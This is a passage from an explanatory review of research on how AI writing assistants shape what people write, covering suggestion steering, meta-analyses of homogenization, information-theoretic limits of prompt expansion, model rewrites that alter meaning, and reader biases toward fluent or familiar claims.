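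They also concluded that the models did not affect what people wrote themselves. For short phrases, they compared the writers' own text with essays that people wrote alone, and found similar patterns. For key points, they could compare only the two assisted groups, so they would have missed any influence on people's own arguments that was the same for both models. The keystroke method also credits a point to the writer whenever the writer typed it, even if the idea came from a suggestion the writer had just seen.

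### Suggestions that steer a writer without being accepted

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, in which people gave their opinion on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that the experimenters had set up to favour or criticise social media. Its suggestions appeared at the cursor when the writer stopped typing for about two seconds.

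The researchers sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic would appear in the essay by 3.97. When they counted only words that the writers had typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65. For example, if 20 percent of people would otherwise mention addiction, about 50 percent would mention it after seeing a suggestion about it, and about 29 percent would mention it in words they typed themselves.

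Part of this association must come from the writers' text influencing the suggestions. The assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so someone already starting to write about addiction would have received suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis isn't strictly causal. The contrast between the two assistants is better evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote. Everyone answered the same question, but people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world.

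The factor of 1.65 doesn't isolate the effect of rejected suggestions either, because a writer might accept a sentence about addiction and then add to it. The evidence on rejection comes from interviews with another 19 people, who watched replays of their own sessions. Two said they argued against suggestions they disliked, and so wrote about a topic the assistant had chosen. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions critical of it because "they weren't wrong".

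In what Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing, the writer judges whether a suggestion is acceptable instead of working out what to say. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Most participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything, but they could only choose among the ideas they saw. They then often added examples from their own lives, so an essay could contain a lot of personal material and still follow the assistant's outline.

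Reading suggestions also took time. On average, participants accepted about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a four-minute session. The researchers estimate that writers spent at least 37 seconds of that time evaluating them, and writers would otherwise have spent some of those seconds thinking of something to say.

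A pupil with nothing in mind may welcome this kind of interruption. A pupil who has noticed something about the hall clock has more to lose, because the assistant may offer a ready-made sentence about school community before the pupil has worked out why that detail matters. An assistant without a fixed opinion would steer people less consistently in one direction, but it would still have to suggest something.

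### Outlines and second assistants

If finished sentences crowd out a writer's own thoughts, vaguer help might do less harm. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read an O. Henry short story and complete two writing tasks, one with a suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a bullet-point outline for the creative one.

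The researchers compared each response with the suggestion for that task. Responses from people who had not seen the suggestion showed how much overlap to expect by chance. The complete answer increased the share of words in common from 0.104 to 0.128, while the outline had almost no effect (0.082 to 0.087). The outline did bring the tone of people's responses closer to its own.

It is too early to conclude that outlines protect originality. The format changed along with the task, so the analytical task, rather than the format, may have led people to stay closer to the suggestion. Text that follows an outline closely will also share few words with it, because the writer still has to supply most of the words. Of the 37 participants who reported using their suggestion, 22 had received the outline and 15 the complete answer. Most described taking direction from the suggestion, and fewer mentioned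 wording. An outline could therefore lead people to make the same argument in their own words.

Another approach is to give writers more than one source of advice. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* describes an experiment in which people had five minutes to write each of two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some had no AI, some could chat with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some had both models at once, in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The models gave brief feedback as the draft developed.

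| Result | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on a scale from 1 to 5 | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Average similarity of key points | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Both kinds of help improved the essays, according to GPT-5.2, which graded them and agreed fairly well with human raters on a sample. GPT-5.2 was also one of the assistants, so it may have favoured essays that followed its own advice. Using one assistant made the essays' key points slightly but significantly more alike, while using two left them about as varied as those of people who wrote alone.

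The advantage of two assistants over one is uncertain, because the direct comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). If it is real, it may come more from the two roles than from the second model. Different companies' models tend to give similar answers to the same request, and the one-assistant group included users of each model. The experiment can't settle this because it never gave both roles to a single model. Exclusion rules also removed about 41 percent of participants, probably in part because some of them were automated. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

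### The pooled estimates

Single experiments on this subject tend to be small and use different tasks, which makes it useful to combine them. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between the two groups' average similarity divided by the spread of the scores:

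$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version, puts the pooled estimate at 0.334, which is conventionally a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted text is more like the other texts in its group than about 63 percent of unassisted texts are. The estimate held up when the researchers varied their method, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, did not explain it.

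Homogenization was strongest when people had to come up with ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found no strong evidence of differences between open-ended exercises, writing and visual art. A letter about whether to repair the hall clock might count as either writing or a defined problem, so the average may understate the effect for such letters.

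De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, and that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Each finding is based on a small group of studies.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a reduction in the diversity of ideas more than twice as large as de Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate. It combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did better on creative tasks than people working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, which the paper describes as a large effect.

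The two meta-analyses cover different sets of studies, and standardised differences are hard to compare when the scores have different spreads. A gap of 0.02 in embedding similarity gives a $d$ of 0.33 if the standard deviation is 0.06, but 0.87 if it is 0.023. Studies that average each person's similarity to everyone else usually have a smaller spread than studies that score individual pairs, so the same convergence can give a larger $d$. The direction of the effect is the same in both meta-analyses, but neither shows how many fewer claims a group of writers would make.

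At least one experiment found the opposite. Ashkinaze and colleagues, cited in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, showed people example ideas before asking for their own, then used those answers as examples for later participants. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, but it did not make individual ideas more creative. The comparison group probably explains why this result differs, because its members also saw examples, written by earlier participants, and may have anchored on them. AI ideas could add variety when people would otherwise keep reusing a small set of examples, even if the same ideas would reduce variety among people who would otherwise start from nothing.

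In a larger study, *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and measured how much each additional essay added to the range of ideas. An additional human essay added more new ideas than an additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing the prompts and settings did not eliminate the gap. GPT-4 wrote its essays without human help, so applicants who use it but add their own experiences should produce essays that are less alike.

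A later project, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues' *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compares statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers hypothesize that models make wording more varied while ideas converge. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the work, covers four US universities. This kind of comparison doesn't separate people who used a model for ideas from those who used it for polish or didn't use it, so even a clear shift would not show which kind of help caused it.

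### Is writing thinking?

The experiments compare finished texts, so they can't show what claims a writer would have found by drafting without AI. Many critics of AI assistance believe those claims are the greatest loss, because they hold that writers discover what they think by composing sentences.

In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economic historian Johan Fourie (2026) describes a historian who finds an archival document that a familiar explanation of the period can't account for, but an unfamiliar one can. If the historian asks a model for a draft before putting the problem into words, the model will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. The historian can still change the draft, but is then revising a finished text instead of constructing an account from the evidence.

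Research on writing supports the case for composing by hand. Linda Flower and John Hayes described writers as moving back and forth between planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing them. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished knowledge telling, in which people write down what they already know, from knowledge transforming, in which the writing changes what they understand. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argues that writers work out the details of an argument only by writing it, and often discover then that its foundations are faulty.

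Fourie accepts that writing can shape thought but argues that the two are not the same. Writing includes at least seven tasks, among them putting settled content into grammatical sentences, making a vague idea explicit, producing alternatives and deciding what the evidence supports. A researcher who has good data but writes English slowly could hand much of the first task to a model and still do the others. Requiring such researchers to write all their own prose would mostly penalize them for having a different native language.

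Fourie also argues that fast drafting can help people think by letting them compare more versions of an argument. Suppose a draft takes an hour to write and twenty minutes to judge. In ten hours, an author can write and judge seven drafts. If drafting took no time, the author could judge thirty. The best of thirty should be better than the best of seven, provided the versions really differ. Since models tend to give the same few answers, thirty drafts from one model might contain fewer distinct arguments than seven from the author.

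McCloskey's more fundamental objection is that the calculation assumes producing a draft and judging it are separate activities. Fourie concedes that the article cannot fully answer this. The assumption is most reasonable for writing such as a routine description of a method, and least reasonable for an original argument from unsettled evidence. By Fourie's account, then, delegation is most dangerous where a writer is most likely to arrive at a novel claim.

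Some novel claims, though, come from observation rather than writing. The pupil who wrote about the broken clock noticed people asking each other the time, and counted. Drafting would not have produced that observation, and a model with no access to what happened in the hall could not have supplied it. But trying to explain why the count mattered may have been what led the pupil to think that the new pupils would go back to standing by the radiators if the school fixed the clock. If a model had written the explanation first, the pupil would not have had that occasion to think of it.

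Fourie says that nobody has tested whether a generated draft anchors scholars in this way. *Reactive Writers* makes the effect plausible, since it found that people often began judging suggestions before they had finished thinking, but its participants were crowd workers writing short opinion pieces.

Fourie favours writing one's own account first and bringing in the model afterwards. Dong and Yakura cite two studies in which people who thought independently before using a model kept more of their original ideas than people who began with it. These findings support having ideas first, which requires less than writing a full account. To test whether the writing itself matters, an experiment would need one group to write a full draft before seeing the model's suggestions and another to spend the same time making notes or talking the problem through. If both groups produced the same number of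 novel claims, pupils could safely wait to write their drafts until after they had used the model.

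## What happens when a model expands or rewrites a writer's text

Many people turn to a model only after deciding what to say. A pupil might type "letter to the school paper, leave the hall clock broken, it gets people talking to new kids" and ask for 400 words. Another might write the whole letter and ask the model to correct it. The model has to make up most of the first letter because it has only 17 words to work from, while it could in principle keep everything the second pupil wrote.

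### How much a prompt can carry

The blog post *The human input is more interesting* quotes the computer scientist Clayton Ramsey's essay *I'd Rather Read the Prompt*, which concludes that a model's output "has less substance than the prompt". Ramsey argues that people make creative work to share their own experience, and the model has none to add.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes part of this claim precise. Let $A$ be what the writer wants to convey, $P$ the prompt and $T$ the finished text. The mutual information $I(A;P)$ is the amount by which knowing the prompt reduces a reader's uncertainty about the writer's aim, on average. The usual unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model sees only the prompt, then

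$$I(A;T) \le I(A;P)$$

The proof takes one step. There are two ways to divide up what the prompt and the text together reveal about the aim:

$$I(A;P) + I(A;T \mid P) = I(A;T) + I(A;P \mid T)$$

The second term on the left is what the text reveals about $A$ to someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero because the model's only input was the prompt. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(A;T)$ cannot exceed $I(A;P)$.

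Suppose a pupil could have any of eight equally likely reasons for leaving the clock alone. That is three bits of uncertainty, and a prompt that rules out six of the reasons conveys two bits. The model may then write 400 words that give one of the two remaining reasons without hedging, but it will be the pupil's reason only half the time.

In the inequality, the prompt includes everything the writer gives the model, including saved instructions, earlier chats and uploaded notes. Writers can also add information after the model responds. Choosing one of eight drafts adds up to three bits, and editing the chosen draft adds more.

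A more serious objection is that an expanded text can still teach its reader something new, because the inequality only limits what the text can reveal about its writer. If a prompt asks why all the clocks in a school stop at once, the model might explain that a single master clock drives them, which many of the newspaper's readers would not know. Ramsey's conclusion is therefore too strong for explanatory writing, where an expanded text can make novel claims that were not in the prompt. But the model cannot supply what only the writer knows. If the prompt leaves out the pupil's count, the letter will either omit it or include an invented one.

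### Few decisions, many words

*The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (Kreminski, 2024) describes the same shortage in terms of decisions. A text of 1,500 words normally results from roughly 1,500 or more decisions. Grammar forces some of the words, but the writer also has to choose the points, the evidence and the order. Until recently, nobody could make a text longer without deciding what to add. Someone who uses AI to expand one sentence into an essay leaves most of those decisions to the software. Kreminski calls the result a "dearth of the author".

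On this account, different writers' texts become more alike because the writers leave choices to a tool that makes similar choices in similar situations. The more choices they leave to it, the more alike the texts will be. Kreminski expects the effect to be strongest for inexperienced writers, who are more likely to treat the software as an authority.

The account also explains why people disagree about whether machine-made work is "soulless". Most people have seen mainly output that took almost no effort, while some enthusiasts discard dozens of versions before they keep one, so both may be right about the work they know. Selection alone adds little, however, because picking one of 64 versions contributes at most six bits of information, no more than freely choosing one word from 64. Most of an enthusiast's influence must therefore come from revising the prompt between attempts.

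Kreminski's paper is a short conceptual argument and doesn't measure decisions. Counting decisions also treats them as equal, although the pupil's one decision to defend a broken clock matters more than a hundred choices of adjective. A letter expanded from the 17-word prompt can keep the pupil's novel claim, but it adds about 380 words that the pupil did not think of and the reader has to read.

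### Accepting the default

Writers could avoid the shortage by telling the model more, but this takes time. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) work out what happens when each writer weighs that time against the result.

They represent a writer's aim by a number, $\theta$, such as the preferred length of an abstract or the political slant of a news article. Aims follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$. The model knows this curve but not where any particular writer is on it. It receives a signal $s$, which is the writer's aim plus a random error with variance $\sigma_U^2$. Longer prompts, more examples and further rounds of correction all make the error smaller. The model then returns its best guess:

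$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sigma_p^2\, s + \sigma_U^2\, \mu}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_U^2}$$

The model's estimate of what the writer wants is a weighted average of what the writer asked for and what people usually want. The vaguer the request, the more weight goes to what people usually want.

If the mean is 0 and the aims and errors each have a variance of 1, the two weights are equal and the model returns half the signal. The signals have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and halving them divides their variance by four, so the outputs have a variance of 0.5. That is half the variance of the aims, so by this measure the group's texts have lost half their variety. This happens even though the model has no typicality bias or mode collapse and gives every writer the best guess the evidence allows. The guesses cluster because a good guess from vague evidence stays close to the average.

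More prompting restores some of the variety. If each prompt conveys the writer's aim with an independent error of the same size, the output variance rises to 0.67 with two prompts and 0.9 with nine.

The model could instead pick an aim at random from those that fit the signal, in proportion to their probability. In the one-prompt example, this brings the output variance back to 1, the same as the variance of the writers' aims, but doubles the average squared error from 0.5 to 1 because the extra variety comes from chance. Castro and colleagues expect that random selection would reduce homogenization in their full model without eliminating it.

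In the full model, each writer chooses how precise to be by minimising the expected squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of information conveyed. The table gives the solution when the variance of aims and $\lambda$ are both 1 and every writer uses the AI.

| Distance of aim from the average | Information conveyed, in bits | Average distance of output from the average | Expected squared error |
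|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 2.56 | 0.32 |

The 61 percent of writers whose aims are within about 0.87 of the average accept the default text and add nothing. Those just inside that limit lose the most, because their aims are a little unusual but not unusual enough to make the effort worthwhile. Writers with very unusual aims put in more effort and get closer to what they wanted. If writers can also do the work themselves for a fixed amount of effort, those with the most unusual aims will do so, and their texts don't change at all.

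Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the model, the outputs always vary less than the writers' aims, and the gap widens as communication takes more effort. They also consider what happens when developers train the next model on these outputs. In the one-prompt example, a second model trained on outputs with a variance of 0.5 gives even more weight to the average, and its own outputs have a variance of 0.22. The third model's outputs have a variance of 0.07. In the paper's full mathematical model, writers respond by changing their effort, and the outcome depends on the people with the most unusual aims. If there is a limit to how unusual anyone's aim can be, and nobody can opt out, all outputs eventually become identical. Letting people work alone prevents this by keeping some unusual texts in the training data.

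These results are mathematical, not observational. A single number represents length or slant better than it represents claims, because claims such as "repair the clock" and "leave it broken" have no midpoint. When the prompt is vague, the best guess is the most common claim. If 60 percent of pupils want to say that schools should be friendlier, and the other 40 percent have 40 different ideas, a model that receives only "write a letter to the school paper" will be right most often if it always writes about friendliness. The other 40 ideas then disappear, whereas a preference for slightly longer letters would only shrink.

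### Essays and reviews written mostly by a model

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of a pull towards a default. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

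Of the 55 people who used the model, 12 refused to let it write any of their essay, and another 16 had it write less than 40 percent, mostly using it for information or advice. The remaining 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

This is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that seven in ten people changed their position. If 30 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

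Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Castro and colleagues' model would predict this if heavy users knew the text didn't quite match their aims but considered it close enough.

The comparison has an important weakness because access to the model was random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to delegate the essay, and would have written neutral essays more often anyway. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If the lighter users wrote neutral essays 30 percent of the time, like the people without AI, about 40 percent of the 55 essays would be neutral, and 100 participants are too few to distinguish that reliably from 30 percent.

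Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. The participants' own ratings of voice suggest the same, but nobody can check the conclusion without a record of those opinions. The questionnaire before the task included questions about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but none about money.

Abdulhai and colleagues found further signs of a default in peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. A commercial detector had classified 21 percent of the conference's 75,000 reviews as machine-written, although the rules prohibited this. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had received one review classified as entirely human and another as entirely machine-written. Because they compared reviews of the same paper, differences between papers cannot explain the result.

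According to the study's abstract, scores in the machine-written reviews were one point higher, but the averages in the detailed results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3. Reviewers chose among scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the difference is less than a sixth of the two-point step between scores.

The two groups differed more in what they discussed. Human reviews were 32 percent more likely to mention a paper's clarity as a strength and 58 percent more likely to mention it as a weakness. Machine-written reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84 percent more likely to comment on whether a method would work at a larger scale. Reviewers can make such comments about almost any paper in the field, but they can say where a paper is unclear only if they had trouble following it.

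The reviews don't show what each reviewer gave the model, which may have been a page of notes or only the paper. Reviewers who break the rules may also be less careful or more lenient than others, so some of the difference could come from the reviewers rather than the model.

### Rewriting a finished draft

A model given a complete draft has access to every claim in it. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it no longer forces a loss of information, because the model could return the draft unchanged. The model's edits determine which parts of the draft survive.

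Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece, received comments from an expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, so that they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

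The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot that contained no human essay. The plot reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, so the human and model-revised essays may be less separate than they look.

The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and grows as their word frequencies diverge. The students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude's averaged 0.48 when it was asked simply to revise the essay, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. Given the same request, the models removed 40 to 60 percent of pronouns and used 57 to 90 percent more adjectives.

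Removing first-person pronouns can also remove evidence. In the separate essays on money, people who wrote alone relied more on personal experience, while heavy AI users' essays contained more statistics and expert opinion. The only data in the pupil's letter, "I counted four times last week", comes from personal experience. An editor who considers the first person too informal may cut it and leave the letter with no data.

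Some revisions changed the writer's argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. The new sentence is fluent, but it reverses the student's reason and no longer supports the conclusion.

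The researchers give examples of changed conclusions but don't count them across the 86 essays, so it is unclear how often this happens. Their measurements also suggest that grammar correction is much safer than the example implies. On one embedding scale, grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when the models received only the draft. When the models also received the expert's comments, the shifts were 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Some of the extra change may have come from following the expert's advice.

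The instruction that the researchers call "minimal" also asked for more than its name suggests, because it told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Without the expert's comments, this instruction shifted the essays by 0.347 for Gemini and 0.240 for GPT-5 mini on a second embedding scale, compared with 0.039 and 0.051 for grammar edits. A pupil who asks for a rewrite can therefore expect about five to nine times as much change as one who asks for corrections. All three models were small or already old when the study appeared, and it does not show whether the best current models make fewer unrequested changes.

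### Similar style, similar meaning

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is more reassuring about content. It covers more than 880,000 texts and finds that rewriting makes styles more alike but keeps the core content. Three of the researchers also wrote *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, which argues that language models favour probable text.

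For the rewriting test, the researchers took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all older than ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote them under instructions such as "Rephrase the following text" or to use the best grammar. Each text received a complexity score, the average of five measures:

- the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same
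- the unpredictability of its words, given how often each one occurs
- the number of different words divided by the total
- the number of words that occur only once
- the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its object

Sourati and colleagues then compared the variance of these scores before and after rewriting. A high variance means some texts are much more complex than others. The statistically significant reductions in variance ranged from 21 to 50 percent. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, for example, the variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045.

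Rewriting usually makes texts more uniform in complexity, but not with every model and instruction. Gemini's rephrasing of the stories produced a smaller drop in variance that could have been due to chance. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

The same measure has fallen in published writing. Sourati and colleagues tracked it from 2018 in Reddit stories, local news articles and paper abstracts. In all three, the variance declined faster after ChatGPT's release than the earlier trend would predict. However, it was already falling in the abstracts, and the faster decline could also have other causes.

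The researchers therefore tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as machine-written predicted later changes in variance. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile because the test used lags of up to 20 months, which meant estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

To check whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning, the team compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite. The similarity was above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts on a scale from 1 (mostly different information) to 3 (only minor differences), and the average was 2.97.

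Both checks are weak evidence about whether rewrites keep individual claims. The study gives no similarity score for rewrites that had lost or reversed a claim, so we can't tell whether a score of 0.95 would rule them out. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem with embedding scores for answers to a shared request. Even if all 20 rated pairs had kept their meaning perfectly, the ratings would still be compatible with a serious change in up to 14 percent of rewrites. A story can also lose details without its events changing. In one of the study's examples, a prisoner struggles against leather bindings on a wooden chair. The version rewritten for conciseness keeps the prisoner, the chair and the struggle but drops the leather and the wood.

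Rewriting also made writers' traits harder to predict from their text. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict traits such as age group, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then applied it to the rewritten ones. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For the age groups of members of the US Congress, the software scored 0.351 on the original speeches and 0.260 on the rewrites, compared with 0.244 for guessing. The rewrites made writers seem older, more often male and more often Democratic than they were.

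The inequality implies that a rewrite based only on the draft cannot contain more information about its writer than the draft does, so some loss is unsurprising. But these tests may overstate the loss, because software trained to detect age in original speeches will miss any signs of age that take another form in the rewritten ones. Retraining the software on rewritten speeches would show how much information was lost.

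### Whether the claims survive

Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes in meaning, while Sourati and colleagues report that meaning hardly changes. The studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Sourati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts rewritten | 86 student opinion pieces | 2,000 stories and abstracts in the main test |
| Models | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro |
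| Instructions | From grammar correction to expansion, with and without expert comments | Rephrasing, correcting and polishing |
| Measure of meaning | Size and direction of the embedding shift | Embedding similarity to the original, plus 20 pairs rated by hand |
| Measure of style | Vocabulary, parts of speech, emotional and analytical words | Variance of a complexity score |

The studies may disagree partly because one team could describe a change as large while the other counted the same change as preserving the meaning. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.32, apart. Most of the shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues report for rewriting and expansion on their second scale are between 0.2 and 0.4. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different embedding models and the shifts come from two-dimensional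 plots.

The findings can also both be true. If every letter in a collection moves a short distance towards the same point, each stays close to its original, but the letters end up closer together. Comparing the directions of the shifts would show this, but measuring each letter's similarity to its original would not.

None of the measures tracks claims from a draft to its revision. Complexity scores don't depend on claims at all. "Leave the hall clock broken" and "Repair the hall clock soon" each have five different words in the same grammatical structure, so they get identical scores on all five measures even though they give opposite instructions. Embeddings reflect content, but reversing a claim may change them very little.

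A direct test would list the claims in each draft and check whether the revision still implies them. Wright and colleagues' method of extracting and matching claims could do this. The polished version of the pupil's paragraph about the clock drops at least five claims from the original: the school should leave the clock broken, people now have to ask each other the time, this is mostly how anyone talks to the new pupils, it happened four times last week, and a repair would send the new pupils back to the radiators.

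The test should also record how unusual each claim was, because unusual ones may be at greater risk. A possible reason follows from Castro and colleagues' formula, if we treat the draft as an imperfect signal of what the writer meant. Suppose a claim is three standard deviations from what people usually say. If the model treats the draft as nearly free of error, with an error variance of 0.1, its best estimate of the intended claim is 2.7. If it treats the draft as unreliable, with an error variance of 1, the estimate is 1.5. An average claim stays the same in both cases.

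An editor who finds many mistakes in a draft has good reason to expect more. The pupil who wrote "leave the hall clock broke" made a grammatical mistake and a surprising recommendation, and a model that corrects improbable text could treat both as mistakes. If so, polishing would do the most damage to writers who struggle to express new ideas. Neither study tested this, since neither recorded which claims were new to readers.

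An average over all claims could hide such damage. If a letter made 20 claims and lost only the one about leaving the clock broken, it would still have kept 95 percent of its claims.

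## How readers and graders judge fluent and original text

The quality scores in these experiments came from online participants, trained raters and other language models. Any of these judges may give higher scores to smooth prose or familiar claims. If they do, quality and originality will seem to conflict even when a writer could achieve both.

### Easy to read, easy to believe

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stand out on white, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often,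 although colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true.

The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues estimated at 0.49 after combining 70 studies. Repetition also matters more for originality. Readers of a school newspaper have often heard that schools should help students connect, but never that a school should leave its hall clock broken, so the first claim has an advantage even if both are stated equally plainly.

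In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) describes five questions people may ask to decide whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they know, is consistent, is supported by evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can answer each question by examining the details or by noticing how easily they take the claim in, and in each case, ease makes them more likely to accept the claim. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, add that people prefer things they find easy to perceive. A teacher might therefore give a smooth essay higher marks for its argument as well as its style.

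Text that is difficult to read can also raise a score. In another experiment, participants judged a product more innovative when its description was in a hard-to-read font, apparently because they took the effort as a sign that the product was unfamiliar. If readers treat clumsy prose the same way, they may rate a rough essay lower for quality but higher for originality than a smooth essay with the same claims. Fluency alone would then produce a negative correlation between the two ratings.

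### Whether evaluators penalise novelty or risk

The best evidence that experts mark down new ideas comes from science funding. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a grant competition on endocrine-related disease at a US medical school. They collected 150 short proposals and recruited 142 medical researchers to evaluate them. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

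To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal about 12 standard subject terms. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of each proposal's pairs of terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science research, and ranked the proposals by this share. Twelve terms make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 11 new pairs would have a share of one sixth.

In a linear fit, scores fell by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal. This estimate uses the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university and adjusts for differences between evaluators, topics, authors' publication records and features such as length. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, so the evaluators seem to have valued novelty up to a point.

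Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misunderstood the most novel proposals, because experts judge unfamiliar ideas using knowledge that does not fit them. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average. But they point out that scores for novel proposals varied no more than those for other proposals, whereas the true results of risky projects should vary more.

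That argument is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator gives each proposal a single number. Suppose a conventional project is certain to have an impact of 6, while a novel one has a 30 percent chance of 10 and a 70 percent chance of 2. The novel project's expected impact is 4.4, so evaluators who understood these odds would all give it about 4. Their scores would agree closely even though the project's impact could be either 2 or 10. A funder could separate bias from a fair judgement of risk by awarding some grants by lottery and comparing how the novel and conventional projects turned out.

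A head teacher who reads the pupil's letter faces the same problem. The claim about the clock is new but may be wrong, since four conversations in a week are little evidence. A low mark could reflect reasonable doubt about the claim. A grader can make the reason for the mark clearer by scoring the quality of the argument separately from how likely the claim is to be true.

Readers of poetry may have less reason to penalize novelty, because they lose little by enjoying a strange poem. In West and Potts's study, for instance, judges did not systematically rank original poems lower.

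### Language models as judges

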